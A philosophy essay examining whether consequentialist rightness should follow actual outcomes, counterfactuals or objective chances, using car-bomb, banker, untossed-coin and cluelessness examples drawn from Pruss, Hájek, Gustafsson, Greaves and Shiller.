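The mixed rule has a worse fault when an act succeeds, and this fault doesn't depend on any principle about invariance. Suppose the driver has two unreliable cars, one red and one blue, and each has a 70% chance of getting her to hospital and a 30% chance of killing her. She takes the red car and arrives safely. By the mixed rule, taking the red car is worth 100 and taking the blue car is worth only its expected value, 70. So taking the red car was right and taking the blue car was wrong, although they were equally good options before she set out. This comparison is unfair because it includes the good luck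 of the option she tried but leaves out the equally likely good luck of the one she didn't.

### Wrong whatever she does

In his reply to the commenter, Pruss suggested that the unlucky ignition might be a slightly better way to run the case, but it is much better. By the mixed rule, the driver acted wrongly when she turned the key of the sound car and it exploded, and staying to treat the wound would have been right. But if she had stayed, turning the key would have been worth 99.9999999999, so staying would have been wrong. As Pruss says in the comments, nothing she could have done would have been right if she had done it.

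This breaks a second principle, satisfiability, which requires that in any choice among finitely many acts, at least one would not be wrong if the agent performed it. (The principle is limited to finitely many acts because in an infinite series, each might be worse than the next.) One reason to accept it, which Gustafsson takes from Bykvist, is that theories of what to do should ideally guide people, and a theory can't guide someone who has no way of complying with it. The principle holds in the lucky ignition, where either act would be right if the driver performed it, but fails in the unlucky ignition, where either would be wrong.

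Here one option is always right, but it is whichever one the driver doesn't take. Gustafsson calls this a "variance dilemma". In the more familiar kind of dilemma, every option is wrong. Bykvist, who is willing to give up invariance, finds variance dilemmas especially troublesome. In a passage that Spencer quotes, Bykvist says it is "cold comfort" to an agent that some available act is right if she can't comply with the theory.

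In the same notation as before, the mixed rule gives

C(turn) = {stay} and C(stay) = {turn}.

Spencer calls permissions like these "elusive", since the agent would lose them by using them, and he argues that they are impossible. His main premise is that whatever makes it permissible to choose an act must still hold if the agent chooses that act. This rules out the permission to stay in the unlucky ignition. Staying is supposed to be permissible because turning the key caused an explosion, but there would have been no explosion if the driver had stayed. The premise doesn't rule out the permission to turn the key in the lucky ignition, because that permission depends on the driver's survival, and she does survive when she turns it.

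*Stable and unstable choices* (2019) proposes a similar condition for rational choice. It is irrational, on this proposal, to accept a theory on which choosing one of the best options can stop it from being one of the best. The paper uses the condition against theories of distribution that give weight to the status quo, but the mixed rule fails it too. After the explosion, staying was the better option, and choosing it would have made it the worse one. (Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, discuss a related fault in theories on which an obligation concerning some future act is sure to be reversed before the time comes, whatever the agent does in the meantime.)

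The commenter tried to save the externalist from this conclusion too. Staying would have been wrong at the time, the commenter argued, but since physics is full of chance, it might have turned out to be the right thing to have done. The commenter concluded that there is something that would have been right if the driver had done it. But this infers "would" from "might". On the figures used here, staying is certain to yield 60, which is less than the expected value of turning the key. Even if staying were a gamble too, its result would have to be worth at least 99.9999999999 for staying to be right by the mixed rule, and a small chance of that doesn't show that staying *would* have been right.

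The problem is more common than examples involving quantum accidents suggest. Suppose that ordinary hazards give the journey to hospital a 70% chance of success, and that these hazards really are matters of chance. Driving then has an expected value of 70, compared with 60 for staying at home, so it is the better bet. But there is a 30% chance that she will die on the way, and if she does, the mixed rule implies that she was wrong to drive and would also have been wrong to stay at home. The same thing happens whenever somebody turns down a safe option for a better gamble and ends up with less than the safe option offered.

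The externalist can reply that before the driver turned the key of the sound car, turning it was almost certain to be right by the mixed rule. Only the accident made it wrong. In the cases that trouble Bykvist, by contrast, a person can see beforehand that whatever she does will be wrong. The mixed rule can therefore guide the driver about as well as the outcome view can, which weakens the objection that it fails to guide people. But the verdict after the event is still very hard to accept. If someone did the wrong thing, we should be able to say what she should have done instead, and here every alternative would also have been wrong.

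### A banker without any luck

Gustafsson argues that the outcome view can violate satisfiability even if an externalist accepts that there are facts about how chancy events would have gone, or supposes that the world is deterministic.

He describes someone choosing between becoming an investment banker and becoming a volunteer worker. Because she is selfish, she will choose banking and do little good with the money she makes. She would do more good as a volunteer, so on the outcome view she acts wrongly. But if she had chosen to volunteer, it would have been because she was less selfish than she actually is. And if that more generous person had gone into banking, she would have used her riches to do far more good than she could as a volunteer. So if she had volunteered, that would have been wrong too.

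The example relies on a standard account of counterfactuals. To find out what would happen if someone did a certain thing, one looks at the closest possible world in which she does it, meaning the complete way things might have been that departs least from how they are. Gustafsson assigns values to three worlds:

| World | Choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the actual world | Banking | 1 |
| 2: the closest to world 1 in which she volunteers | Volunteering | 2 |
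| 3: the closest to world 2 in which she goes into banking | Banking | 3 |

She is in world 1, where banking is worth 1 and volunteering would be worth 2, so banking is wrong. If she volunteered, she would be in world 2, where volunteering is worth 2 and banking would be worth 3, so volunteering would be wrong too. The example works because she keeps her generous character in the banking world closest to world 2, which is therefore not the actual world. She would already have had to be more generous to choose volunteering, so the choice itself wouldn't make her generous.

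On the outcome view, banking can be worth 1 in one case and 3 in another even though it is the same act, because an act's value depends on how it interacts with the rest of the world. The same act can be worth more if a more generous person performs it. The problem remains if we treat selfish banking and generous banking as different acts. Generous banking would not be wrong if she performed it, but in the actual world she can only bank selfishly or volunteer. If she volunteered, generous banking would become available and would be better. The problem also remains if we weaken the principle to require only an act that would be right if she performed it in exactly the same choice situation. If she volunteered, the outcomes of her options would be different, so she would not be in the same situation, and she would still have failed to comply with the theory.

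The most promising objection concerns which worlds count as closest. Suppose the closest world in which she volunteers is the same as the actual one up to the moment of choice, including her selfishness, and a tiny miracle then makes her choose differently. From there, the closest world in which she goes into banking is the actual one. Banking is then worth 1 however she chooses, so volunteering would be right and the example fails. Gustafsson answers that she would then be volunteering against her own judgement and desires, and that it is implausible to assess an option by looking at somebody in such an incoherent state of mind.

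This answer is open to doubt. People quite often act against their own judgement, and someone who wonders how much good she would do as a volunteer may well want to know how much she would do with the character she has. But the outcome view by itself doesn't settle which worlds count as closest, and if Gustafsson's way of ranking them is legitimate, the view violates satisfiability even when no chance events are involved. An externalist who uses Molinism to avoid the dilemma about the lucky ignition still has to answer the banker case.

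A version of the example also applies to the chance view. The original assumes that for each act there is a single closest world in which the agent performs it. Gustafsson notes that someone who rejects this assumption can treat an act's outcome as a spread of probabilities over what might happen, and that the example can then be restated. Suppose a selfish banker has a 10% chance of doing good worth 10 and otherwise does none, for an expected value of 1. Volunteering is certain to do good worth 2. A more generous banker would have a 30% chance of doing good worth 10, for an expected value of 3. The values are again 1, 2 and 3, and each career would be wrong on the chance view if she chose it.

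Whether the chance view faces this problem depends on how people make choices. If the woman could have chosen either career from exactly the same past, she was equally selfish at the time of choice whichever she chose. The chance that she would do good as a banker was then 10% in either case, and volunteering would have been right. The restated example works only if her past would have been at least slightly different had she chosen differently. That would follow if earlier events determine people's choices, which someone can accept while believing that electrons behave unpredictably. So the chance view may still face the problem, but it has a possible defence that the mixed rule lacks.

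### Why subjective probabilities?

If there are no facts about how chancy events would have gone, the first five steps of the argument hold. The sixth holds for externalists who share Moore's reason for caring about results, but not for those who were thinking only of the bomb. The mixed rule also fails, but because of the unlucky ignition. The lucky ignition, which the original post relies on, shows only a breach of invariance, which is tolerable.

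Nothing so far gives the externalist a reason to adopt the subjective-probability view. Pruss objects that on the chance view, an act can be wrong even though it had the better consequences. But the subjective-probability view has the same implication in the known bomb case, where the driver knows about the bomb, turns the key and lives. It also implies that turning the key in the hidden bomb case is right, even though doing so kills the driver and was almost certain to. So if we judge the views by how well their verdicts match actual results, the subjective-probability view does worse than the chance view.

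He seems to think that once the externalist has given up actual results, she has no good reason to stop at the objective chances. But she might have one, because the chance view still lets her say, as she wanted to, that the bomb matters whether or not the driver knows about it. The chance view also avoids the mixed rule's problems in all four car cases, because the state of the car fixes the chances before the driver acts, and they are the same whether or not she turns the key. The last step of the argument therefore needs a further premise, that the chance view is an unstable halfway position between judging the driver by what happened and judging her by what she believed.

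## Is there a fact about what would have happened otherwise?

Suppose the driver with the two unreliable cars has to drive, because she can't treat her wound at home. She takes the red car, which had a 70% chance of getting her to hospital, and dies on the way. On the outcome view, she acted wrongly if the blue car would have got her there, but did nothing wrong if she would have died in that one too. The blue car also had a 70% chance of success, and if its success really was a matter of chance, nothing in the world at the time fixed how the drive would have gone. So the outcome view gives a verdict only if there is some further fact about what would have happened.

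### Closest worlds and the untossed coin

Philosophers usually assess counterfactuals by what happens in the closest possible worlds, as Gustafsson does in the banker example. On the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals, "if this glass had dropped, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in all the closest worlds in which it drops. Worlds in which a wizard has made the glass unbreakable don't count, because they are much less like ours.

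Closeness can't simply be overall resemblance, though. In 1975 Kit Fine imagined that President Nixon had a button for launching nuclear missiles at Russia and never pressed it. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world devastated by war. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking what matters for closeness. It matters most to avoid large and widespread breaches of the laws of nature, then to match the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then to avoid small breaches. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. The short circuit would need a small breach and would gain only approximate resemblance, so the world with the war is closer.

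This works well for ordinary machinery, but quantum accidents are harder to handle. Suppose a bomb is wired to a car's ignition, and the driver stays at home. A world in which she turns the key and survives because the electrons tunnel around the igniter breaks no law of nature, so Lewis's ranking gives no obvious reason to treat it as more distant than a world in which the bomb kills her. If the two worlds are equally close, it is false that she would have died if she had turned the key.

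Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who developed this approach at about the same time, disagreed about such ties, as in the case of a fair coin that nobody ever tosses. Lewis held that several worlds can be equally close. Among the closest worlds where somebody tosses the coin, it lands heads in some and tails in others, so "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false. Stalnaker held that exactly one world is always closest, so one of the two claims must be true. But our notion of similarity is too vague to determine which, so each claim is indeterminate.

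Stalnaker's position preserves conditional excluded middle, the principle that either C would have happened if A had, or C would not have happened if A had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives evidence on both sides. Against the principle, Lewis used the example that if Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian, which doesn't seem true, and neither does the claim that Verdi would have been French. In its favour, most people think it 50% likely that an untossed coin would have landed heads if tossed, though they should say 0% if the claim were plainly false. People also hear "it's not the case that you would live if you ate that mushroom" as meaning that you would not live if you ate it. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz note in *Illusions of Commutativity* that the principle has recently become more popular because of evidence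 like this.

Stalnaker's account does little to help an externalist. She needs there to be a fact about whether the blue car would have reached the hospital, and on his account that question has no determinate answer.

### When nothing would have been better

Pruss argued in *Consequentialism and counterfactuals* (2008) that if there are no facts about what would have happened otherwise, the outcome view makes every act right. On that view, an act is wrong only if some alternative would have had a better result. If no interesting counterfactual about a chancy result is true, it is never true that an alternative would have had a better result, so no act is wrong.

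Pruss considered the reply that human affairs are close enough to deterministic for this not to matter. He answered that consequentialists also count distant effects, and that chance is bound to make a difference over a long enough period. For example, a quantum effect in a faulty engine controller might cause a car crash.

His conclusion depends on the wording of the definition. Suppose we say instead that an act is right if and only if its result is at least as good as the result each alternative would have had. If there are no facts about what the alternatives would have led to, chancy choices fail this definition, though they passed the first. The driver who died in the red car acted rightly on the first definition but not on the second. Without such facts, neither definition separates the acts that turn out for the best from the ones that don't. If there were always a fact about what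 each alternative would have led to, the definitions would agree, which may be why consequentialists have seldom worried about which one they use.

Heath White, commenting on the post, suggested that the consequentialist needs only a fact about which alternative would have been better, not a fact about exactly what each would have led to. But White also wondered how the relative values could be settled if the outcomes weren't, and Pruss agreed that reasons for doubting that there are facts about the outcomes seem to be reasons for doubting that there are facts about their relative values.

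The suggestion helps in some cases. If the driver takes the red car and arrives safely, her result is worth 100, and the blue car could not have done better, so taking the red car was right. But if the red car kills her, the blue car would have been better on one way of filling in how its drive would have gone, and no better on another. The same problem arises if she stays at home, with a result worth 60, when taking the car could have yielded either 100 or 0. Relative values are unsettled whenever an untaken gamble could have ended either above or below what the agent actually got, and the outcome view and the chance view are most likely to disagree about those choices.

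### An evening at the pub

Hájek first observes that an act nobody performs has no consequences, so the consequentialist must rely on counterfactuals. He then argues that the counterfactuals she needs aren't true.

Hájek begins with indeterminism. Suppose you helped an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub, and consider the first coin toss that would have followed if you had gone. Hájek finds "the coin would have landed heads" so implausible that he offers it as a joke. The claim that ticket 17 would have won the next lottery is equally implausible. A slight change in what you do can also alter the moment at which a child is conceived, and so which sperm reaches the egg and which child is born. That child's own children depend on similar accidents, and so on for the rest of history. Moore's criterion covers the whole future, so it requires a fact about how each of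 these accidents would have turned out.

In Hájek's most striking case, which involves no distant effects, a psychopath is thinking of wiring up a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. If he did so, there would be a 1/2 chance of billions of people dying, so they might die, but it isn't true that they would. A theory that considers only what would happen therefore can't explain why wiring up the device is wrong.

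A consequentialist can reply that people would certainly be exposed to a terrible risk, and that the exposure is itself a bad consequence. Hájek accepts that this gives the right verdict but thinks it makes the act seem much less bad than it is. Dying is worse than being exposed to a risk of death, and the reply leaves out the possible deaths.

Moore could answer part of this. If the psychopath wires up the device and the coin lands tails, Moore could say that the psychopath did nothing wrong and still deserves the strongest condemnation. But suppose the psychopath changes his mind and goes home. On the outcome view, leaving the device alone was his duty only if wiring it up would have been worse, and that depends on how a coin that was never tossed would have landed. The distinction between wrongness and blame doesn't help Moore here, because he lacks a verdict about rightness.

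The device also defeats the natural compromise of counting only short-term consequences described in fairly general terms. Most people would accept that you would have enjoyed yourself for an hour or two at the pub. Hájek thinks even this is false, since you might have got into a fight, but he admits that his is the surprising opinion. But the psychopath's act would have its effects at once, and "the world is destroyed" is a fairly general description.

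### Seventeen milliseconds

Even determinism may not settle what would have happened if you had gone to the pub. Under determinism, the state of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that follows, but "if you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify a state of the world. You might have walked in 17 milliseconds after a given second, or 18, and Hájek thinks there is no fact about which it would have been. He imagines that the first arrival would lead to the birth of latter-day Buddhas and Einsteins and the second to latter-day Hitlers and Stalins, though he tells the reader not to take this too seriously. If the difference could be anywhere near that large, going to the pub has no definite value, and its value isn't even confined to a range that is clearly above or below the value of helping the old lady.

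This is also a reply to White's suggestion. Over the whole of history, the possible results of almost any act range from wonderful to horrific, so the relative values of acts are no more settled than their outcomes. There would then be no fact about whether giving to Oxfam would turn out better than going on a killing spree. Hájek thinks a theory is absurd if it makes the moral choice between them indeterminate.

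He credits Jean-Paul Vessel with an earlier version of part of the argument. In Vessel's 2003 example, a powerful demon invites a utilitarian called Sam to toss a fair coin. The consequences differ enormously depending on whether Sam accepts and, if he does, on how the coin lands. Vessel assumes determinism, but "if Sam were to toss the coin" covers many ways of tossing it, some of which lead to heads and others to tails. Sam can't control his hand well enough to choose between them, so nothing makes the worlds with heads closer to the actual world than the worlds with tails. On Lewis's account, it is then neither true that the coin would land heads nor true that it would land tails.

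Hájek argues that describing the act more precisely doesn't help, because a precise enough description no longer picks out anything you can choose to do. Even if God told you that the 17-millisecond arrival would be the good one, you couldn't arrive at that moment rather than the next, because nobody has such fine control over their movements. Hájek calls this "clumsiness" and thinks it is worse than the better-known problem of "cluelessness", our inability to foresee the long-term effects of an act. It is also worse than the difficulty in Howard-Snyder's chess example, because the novice could beat Karpov if somebody told her the winning moves, but no amount of information would help you to arrive on the right millisecond.

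Choosing an intermediate level of detail doesn't help. You can perhaps choose which second you walk in, but not which tenth of a second, and even fixing the tenth of a second would leave very different futures possible.

Many consequentialists nevertheless write as though each act had a single complete outcome. Hilary Greaves, in a 2016 paper on cluelessness, says that under determinism there is a fact about how all of later history would go if a sufficiently precisely described act were performed. Nair, in *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism*, defines an act's outcome as the possible world that would obtain if the agent performed it, and acknowledges that this assumes there is exactly one such world. Hájek objects that even an exact description of your arrival at the pub covers only a tiny part of the world, and that the laws determine a future only given the state of the whole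 world.

Greaves can answer that when we imagine a different act, we should keep the rest of the world as it actually was. People often reason like this. In an example due to Sidney Morgenbesser, you decline to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. It seems that you would have won if you had bet, because your bet would not have affected the coin.

Hájek first replies that we may hold fixed only what your act wouldn't affect, and that any movement affects much more than people think, because it sends disturbances through the electromagnetic field at the speed of light. This isn't decisive, because Greaves needs to hold the rest of the world fixed only at the moment of the act, and the laws can then determine where the disturbances lead. Hájek's second reply is stronger. Under determinism, you could have gone to the pub only if a law had been broken or the past had been different all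 the way back to the Big Bang, and either change could have come about in many ways. These might leave the rest of the world in slightly different states by the time you arrived. If tiny differences matter as much as everyone in this debate supposes, that is enough for the futures to diverge. Even if Greaves is right, her assumption concerns precisely described acts, so the problem of clumsiness remains.

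Morgenbesser's example also doesn't help with the driver of a wired car who stays at home. The coin in the example landed heads, so there was a result to hold fixed. If the driver never turns the key, no current reaches the igniter, so there is no actual tunnelling, or failure to tunnel, to hold fixed.

In another respect, Hájek's argument is less of a problem for the driver's case than for Moore. Pruss's question is about prudence, so what happens after the driver's death matters only to the comparison between a shorter life and a longer one. In a deterministic world, almost any ordinary way of turning the key would complete the circuit and set off the bomb, whatever the exact millisecond. An externalist about prudence who believed in determinism could therefore still accept "if she turned the key, she would die at once", but chance would make that claim harder to defend.

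### Facts about what never happened

An externalist who accepts indeterminism can still insist that the missing facts exist. Rubio traces the idea to Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit theologian who wanted to explain how God could control history while leaving people free. If God knew what each person would freely do in any circumstances, he could bring about the circumstances in which people would do what he wanted. Adams (1991) explains that foreknowledge is about what will happen, while this "middle knowledge" is about what would happen under various conditions, many of which never arise. *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense* includes conditional excluded middle in its definition of standard Molinism. It contrasts Molinists with Robert Adams, who thinks that nearly all claims about what people would freely do are false, a position that resembles Lewis's on the untossed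 coin.

The modern relatives of Molinism don't require God, and they extend the idea from free choices to everything else. Hájek calls the view "counterfactism", from H. Orri Stefánsson's word "counterfacts", and names John Hawthorne among its other defenders. Counterfactists hold that for any way things might have been different, there is one complete world that would have resulted, and that this is a basic fact that nothing else explains. They go further than Stalnaker, who accepts a single closest world but thinks it is often indeterminate which world that is.

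Comparing counterfactuals with predictions makes their view seem less strange. Many people think that "this coin will land heads" can be true before a chancy toss, as long as the coin does land heads. "Would" is the past tense of "will", so it is natural to treat a counterfactual as a prediction made from a different starting point.

If there are counterfacts, Pruss's dilemma disappears. In the lucky ignition, the electrons would tunnel around the igniter if the driver turned the key. Provided this fact is the same whether or not she turns it, as a Molinist would naturally suppose, turning the key is worth 100 and staying is worth 60 whatever she does. In the unlucky ignition, staying is still worth 60 but turning the key is worth 0, again whatever she does. The externalist can therefore judge all the acts by their results and does not need the mixed rule.

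Hájek's main complaint about positing counterfacts is that nothing seems to make them true. The way a tossed coin lands tests a prediction about it and makes the prediction true or false, but a coin that nobody tosses never provides such a test, and no object or property in the world corresponds to its landing heads. Counterfactists also need an enormous number of these facts, one for every way things might have been different. And since the counterfacts could presumably have been different too, counterfactists need further counterfacts about those possibilities, without end.

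This also creates a problem for ethics. Suppose a driver knows about the bomb, leaves the key alone and treats her wound. If the electrons would have tunnelled, she acted wrongly, but nobody could ever find this out, because nobody could have any evidence about these electrons beyond the chances, which all favour staying. Moore's appeal to what people admit afterwards therefore can't apply here.

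Climenhaga and Rubio argue in *Molinism* that agents would not be free if Molinism were true, because some set of facts would fully explain both a person's action and everything else she does that influences it. This argument bears on the bomb case even though electrons have no freedom, because what happens to the driver after she reaches hospital depends on what the surgeon and many other people choose to do. An externalist who wants a complete outcome therefore needs facts about free choices too. The argument threatens a view without God less, because the Molinism it targets includes the claim that God used his knowledge of these facts in deciding how to create the world.

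Rejecting counterfacts also has drawbacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. For example, quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that all the air would tunnel out of your office if you were in it. You might therefore not breathe normally there, which on his view makes it false that you would. Hájek was still presenting his argument about consequentialism in a lecture at Harvard in April 2025. That September, in a talk in Melbourne called *A Chancy Theory of Counterfactuals* (2025), he proposed that "if A were the case, C would be" is true only if the chance of C given A was exactly 1 shortly before it was settled whether A was true. By this standard, it is false that someone would die if they turned the key of a car wired to a bomb, because the chance of death is less than 1.

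Other philosophers have tried to save ordinary counterfactuals, for example by counting a counterfactual as true if the chance is high enough, as Pruss's externalist does and as Hannes Leitgeb has proposed. But several claims can each be likely enough when their combination is not. If each of a thousand independent events would have a 99% chance of going well, "it would go well" may count as true of each, but the chance that they would all go well is only about 1 in 23,000. This matters little if we only need to know whether a bomb would explode, but it is a serious problem if we need to know the total outcome of an act, which combines a great many separate events.

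Karen Lewis has argued instead that in ordinary conversation we rightly ignore possibilities such as tunnelling, so "you would breathe normally" is true when people ordinarily say it. That would let the externalist say that the driver in the hidden bomb case would die if she turned the key. But as Hájek points out, if the truth of a counterfactual depends on which possibilities the speakers are attending to, and what the driver ought to do depends on counterfactuals, then what she ought to do seems to depend on the conversation. Somebody could change the verdict on her act by mentioning quantum mechanics. Stefánsson's reply avoids this problem because he thinks the chance of tunnelling affects only whether we can know what would happen, but his reply relies on counterfacts.

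### She turned the key, and she lived

The act the agent actually performs raises a separate problem. An externalist who arrives at the mixed rule infers from the driver's survival in the lucky ignition that she would survive if she turned the key. Lewis and Stalnaker both accepted such inferences. The actual world is closer to itself than any other world is, so if she does turn the key, what actually happens determines what would happen if she turned it.

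The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this inference with a conversation about a bet. A friend tells you that if you bet on heads, you would win. You bet on heads, the coin lands heads, and the friend says, "See, I was right!", which seems fair. But it sounds odd to argue that since somebody tossed a fair coin and it landed heads, it would have landed heads if somebody had tossed it. Lewis and Stalnaker thought the inference was valid anyway, and that it sounded odd because of the circumstances in which people normally use counterfactuals. Vessel concluded from consequentialist reasoning about cases like Sam's that the inference must be invalid. Hájek questions it too. He discusses the worry that we judge the act someone performs by its actual consequences but her other acts by counterfactuals. The inference might seem to answer this worry, because it would supply a matching counterfactual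 for the act she performed.

Without counterfacts, though, turning the key still gets full credit for its lucky result through the matching counterfactual, and no act the driver leaves undone can get such credit. An externalist can treat the two acts alike by rejecting the inference from the driver's survival to the claim that she *would* survive if she turned the key.

But rejecting the inference doesn't entitle the externalist to say that the driver acted wrongly because she would die if she turned the key. Most theorists, including those who reject the inference, accept that if A happens, and C would happen if A did, then C happens. The driver turned the key and didn't die, so "if she turned the key, she would die" is false in the lucky ignition, even though the chance of her death was overwhelming. To condemn her act, the externalist has to say that turning the key was almost certain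 to kill her, which is a claim about chances and is still true after she has driven away.

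## Should the verdict follow the objective chances at the time of choice?

On the chance view, the chances each option had before the driver chose determine which option was right. Someone who condemns her act because it was almost certain to kill her therefore doesn't need to know what would have happened if she had stayed at home. Oddie and Menzies (1992), in *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Value*, held that the primary notion for moral theory is what is best "regardless of how things seem to the agent", and that a moral agent's ideal should be to maximise objective value. If the future is open, the definition of objective value must allow for several possible results.

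Hájek defines the objective value of an act *A* as its expected value by the chances at the time of choice, *t*:

EV(*A*) = ch*ₜ*(*O*₁ given *A*) × V(*O*₁) + ch*ₜ*(*O*₂ given *A*) × V(*O*₂) + …

where ch*ₜ* stands for objective chance at *t*. One act is better than another if its score is higher.

The driver with the two unreliable cars shows how this differs from the mixed rule. Taking either car is worth 70, however the journey ends. Even if she dies in the red car, she did nothing wrong by taking it, and taking the blue one wouldn't have been wrong either.

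### What chances offer that counterfactuals don't

An act that nobody performs has no consequences, but outcomes still have chances given that act. Suppose you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. When you chose, the chance that a coin would land heads given that you went to the pub was still 1/2. Hájek points out that this conditional chance is a feature of the actual world, and that most conditional chances have conditions that never come about. He adds that such a chance can exist even if there is no chance of the condition itself. Perhaps a free decision to go to the pub has no chance at all, but the chance of heads given that decision is still 1/2.

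Philosophers also disagree about whether what you ought to do now depends partly on what you would freely do later. *Probabilism* argues that facts about what you would freely do conflict with the idea that freedom requires an open future, and it develops a probabilistic account of obligation instead.

Chances also vary less than results do. Whether a coin lands heads can depend on a minute difference in the toss, but the chance of heads is 1/2 whoever tosses it and, within reason, however high it goes. In the same way, Hájek argues, the exact millisecond at which you enter the pub makes almost no difference to the chance that a future tyrant will be born. Your inability to control the millisecond therefore hardly matters. Comparisons between acts are more stable still, because two expected values can both change a great deal without changing places. (This is less reassuring when two acts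 are nearly tied, though in that case a mistake costs little in expected value.)

Finally, people can often tell which of two acts has the better prospects without knowing any of the chances. They can work out that leaving after rush hour shortens the expected length of a drive across town, even if they have no idea how long the drive will take. Hájek compares this to a Galton board, an upright board with rows of pegs. Balls dropped from the top bounce left or right at each peg and collect in bins at the bottom. Nobody can predict where one ball will end up, but many balls form a bell-shaped heap directly below the point of release, and moving that point left moves the heap left. He thinks that choosing a killing spree over a donation to Oxfam shifts the possible futures towards the bad end in much the same way.

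Mikayla Kelley and Daniel Nolan put to Hájek the worry that many of the events that matter may have no objective chance. The chance view would then give no verdict about them, just as the outcome view gives none where counterfactuals lack a truth value. Hájek replies that everything of interest here has a chance, and that the view needs only comparisons, which may exist where exact numbers don't. Physics does give chances for atomic decay, but it is a much stronger claim that there is a chance that donating to Oxfam will lead to a war in 2300. Hájek knows this and accepts the stronger claim, citing Lewis and Barry Loewer as philosophers with similarly generous views of chance.

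### The bandit's mercy

In 2000, James Lenman objected to consequentialism on the grounds that we are clueless about most of the effects of our acts. In his example, a bandit called Richard destroys a village in what is now southern Germany in about 100 BC, but on a whim spares a pregnant woman called Angie, who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. On the outcome view, Richard's one act of mercy may have been a terrible wrong. Ordinary acts, such as Hájek's trip to the pub, can have such effects too.

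Moore hoped that an act's effects would shrink with time until they hardly mattered. Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* that they grow, because each person whose existence depends on the act goes on to affect others. The good and bad effects won't cancel out either. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse, the total will usually be well away from zero. Its average distance from zero is about 80 units, far more than the value of helping one person across a road, and that distance grows with the square root of the number of effects.

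But the expected value of those 10,000 effects is exactly zero. Greaves uses this to defend judging acts by the agent's credences. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator two centuries later, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. A sensible agent gives both stories the same credence, so they cancel out when the two acts are compared.

This argument doesn't work unchanged for the chance view. If we have no reason to think that helping the old lady makes a dictator more likely, our credences should balance, but the chances might not. For all we know, helping her raises the chance of a dictator by a thousandth, and on the chance view that would count heavily against helping her.

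Shiller (2020), in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, argues that the chances will nearly balance too, provided that chancy events are common. Later chance events dilute the influence of earlier ones, rather as a thorough shuffle removes any advantage from having put the three of diamonds on top of the pack. He imagines two coins, one of which lands heads 98% of the time and the other tails 98% of the time. Someone keeps tossing the same coin until it lands against its bias, then switches to the other, and so on for a hundred tosses. The chance that the last toss lands heads is

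1/2 + 1/2 × 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50.8%

if the heads coin goes first, and about 49.2% if the tails coin does. The first choice mattered enormously to the second toss and hardly at all to the hundredth.

Shiller thinks history is like this. Angie's descendants had to meet the right people at the right moments for two thousand years to produce Hitler in particular, which was extremely unlikely even after Richard spared her. Hitler would not have been born if Richard had killed her, but sparing her need not have made a genocidal dictator in the twentieth century any more likely. Other people would have had much the same chance of producing one if she had died.

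The more general argument is statistical. Each act leaves open an immense number of detailed futures, and Shiller argues that these resemble a random sample of all the futures that were open before. Large random samples from the same population look alike. He estimates very roughly that the total value of the future could take 10³¹ different levels, while a pack of cards can be in about 10⁶⁷ different orders. If each order leads to a different future, one shuffle makes possible far more futures than there are levels of value. Two alternative acts should therefore leave almost the same spread of good and bad futures.

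This improves considerably on Moore's hope, but a small shift in the chances isn't always a small shift in expected value. Shiller gives a shift of 10⁻²⁰ in the chance of genocide as an example of an effect that isn't massive. For his estimate, he also allows for a few quintillion future people. If an act changed the chance of losing a quintillion lives by 10⁻²⁰, the expected difference would be a hundredth of a life, which is probably more than the old lady gains by crossing the road. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the weight that expected utility gives to tiny probabilities of astronomical outcomes is a standing difficulty for using it in ethics.

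Shiller's coins suggest a partial answer. After a thousand tosses, the choice of first coin changes the chance of heads by only about two in a quintillion. That difference keeps shrinking, and the decline will soon outpace almost any growth in the stakes. But human extinction, unlike a switch between coins, can't be reversed, so later chance events wouldn't dilute the effect of an act that slightly raised the chance of extinction next year.

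Greaves describes another kind of case that neither she nor Shiller can dismiss by appeal to symmetry. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out bednets, and charity evaluators rate it highly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and by affecting how many children families have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and this effect could outweigh the lives saved. Because saving children tends to affect population size in a systematic way, there is no reason to expect the effect to cancel out.

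On the Galton board, moving the release point to the left moves the heap to the left because the pegs favour neither side. If a hidden chute halfway down carried balls from the left to the far right, the same move could shift the heap to the right. Population growth may or may not act like such a chute. The chance view therefore answers Lenman well for routine acts such as crossing a road and for lopsided comparisons such as giving to Oxfam versus committing murder. It leaves a donor choosing between two good charities about as clueless as before. If Hájek is right that chances are everywhere, one of the charities has better prospects, but the donor may be unable to find out which.

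### Why expected value?

Pruss (2008) raises a different objection to the chance view in *Utilitarianism deceptive simplicity*, observing that much of utilitarianism's appeal lies in its simple instruction to do whatever produces the most good. If results are a matter of chance and there are no facts about what untaken acts would have led to, utilitarians must replace that instruction with one of many possible formulas for handling the chances. One could pick the act whose worst possible result is least bad, but this is useless in a world full of quantum accidents, because almost every act has the same possible results and only their chances differ. One could also transform the values before averaging them, for example by taking square roots.

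The choice between maximizing expected value and maximizing the expected square root of value affects ordinary decisions. Suppose a driver has a 70% chance of reaching hospital. Reaching it is worth 100, failing to reach it is worth 0, and staying at home is worth 60 for certain. Driving has an expected value of 70, so by the first rule she should drive. By the second, driving scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and staying scores about 7.75, so she should stay.

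Pruss grants that expected value is probably the simplest plausible rule, but thinks it has terrible implications. The rule would require killing one innocent person for a 51% chance of saving two others. It would also favour an act with a 51% chance of doubling humanity's future happiness and a 49% chance of painlessly destroying humanity, since 0.51 × 2 is slightly more than 1.

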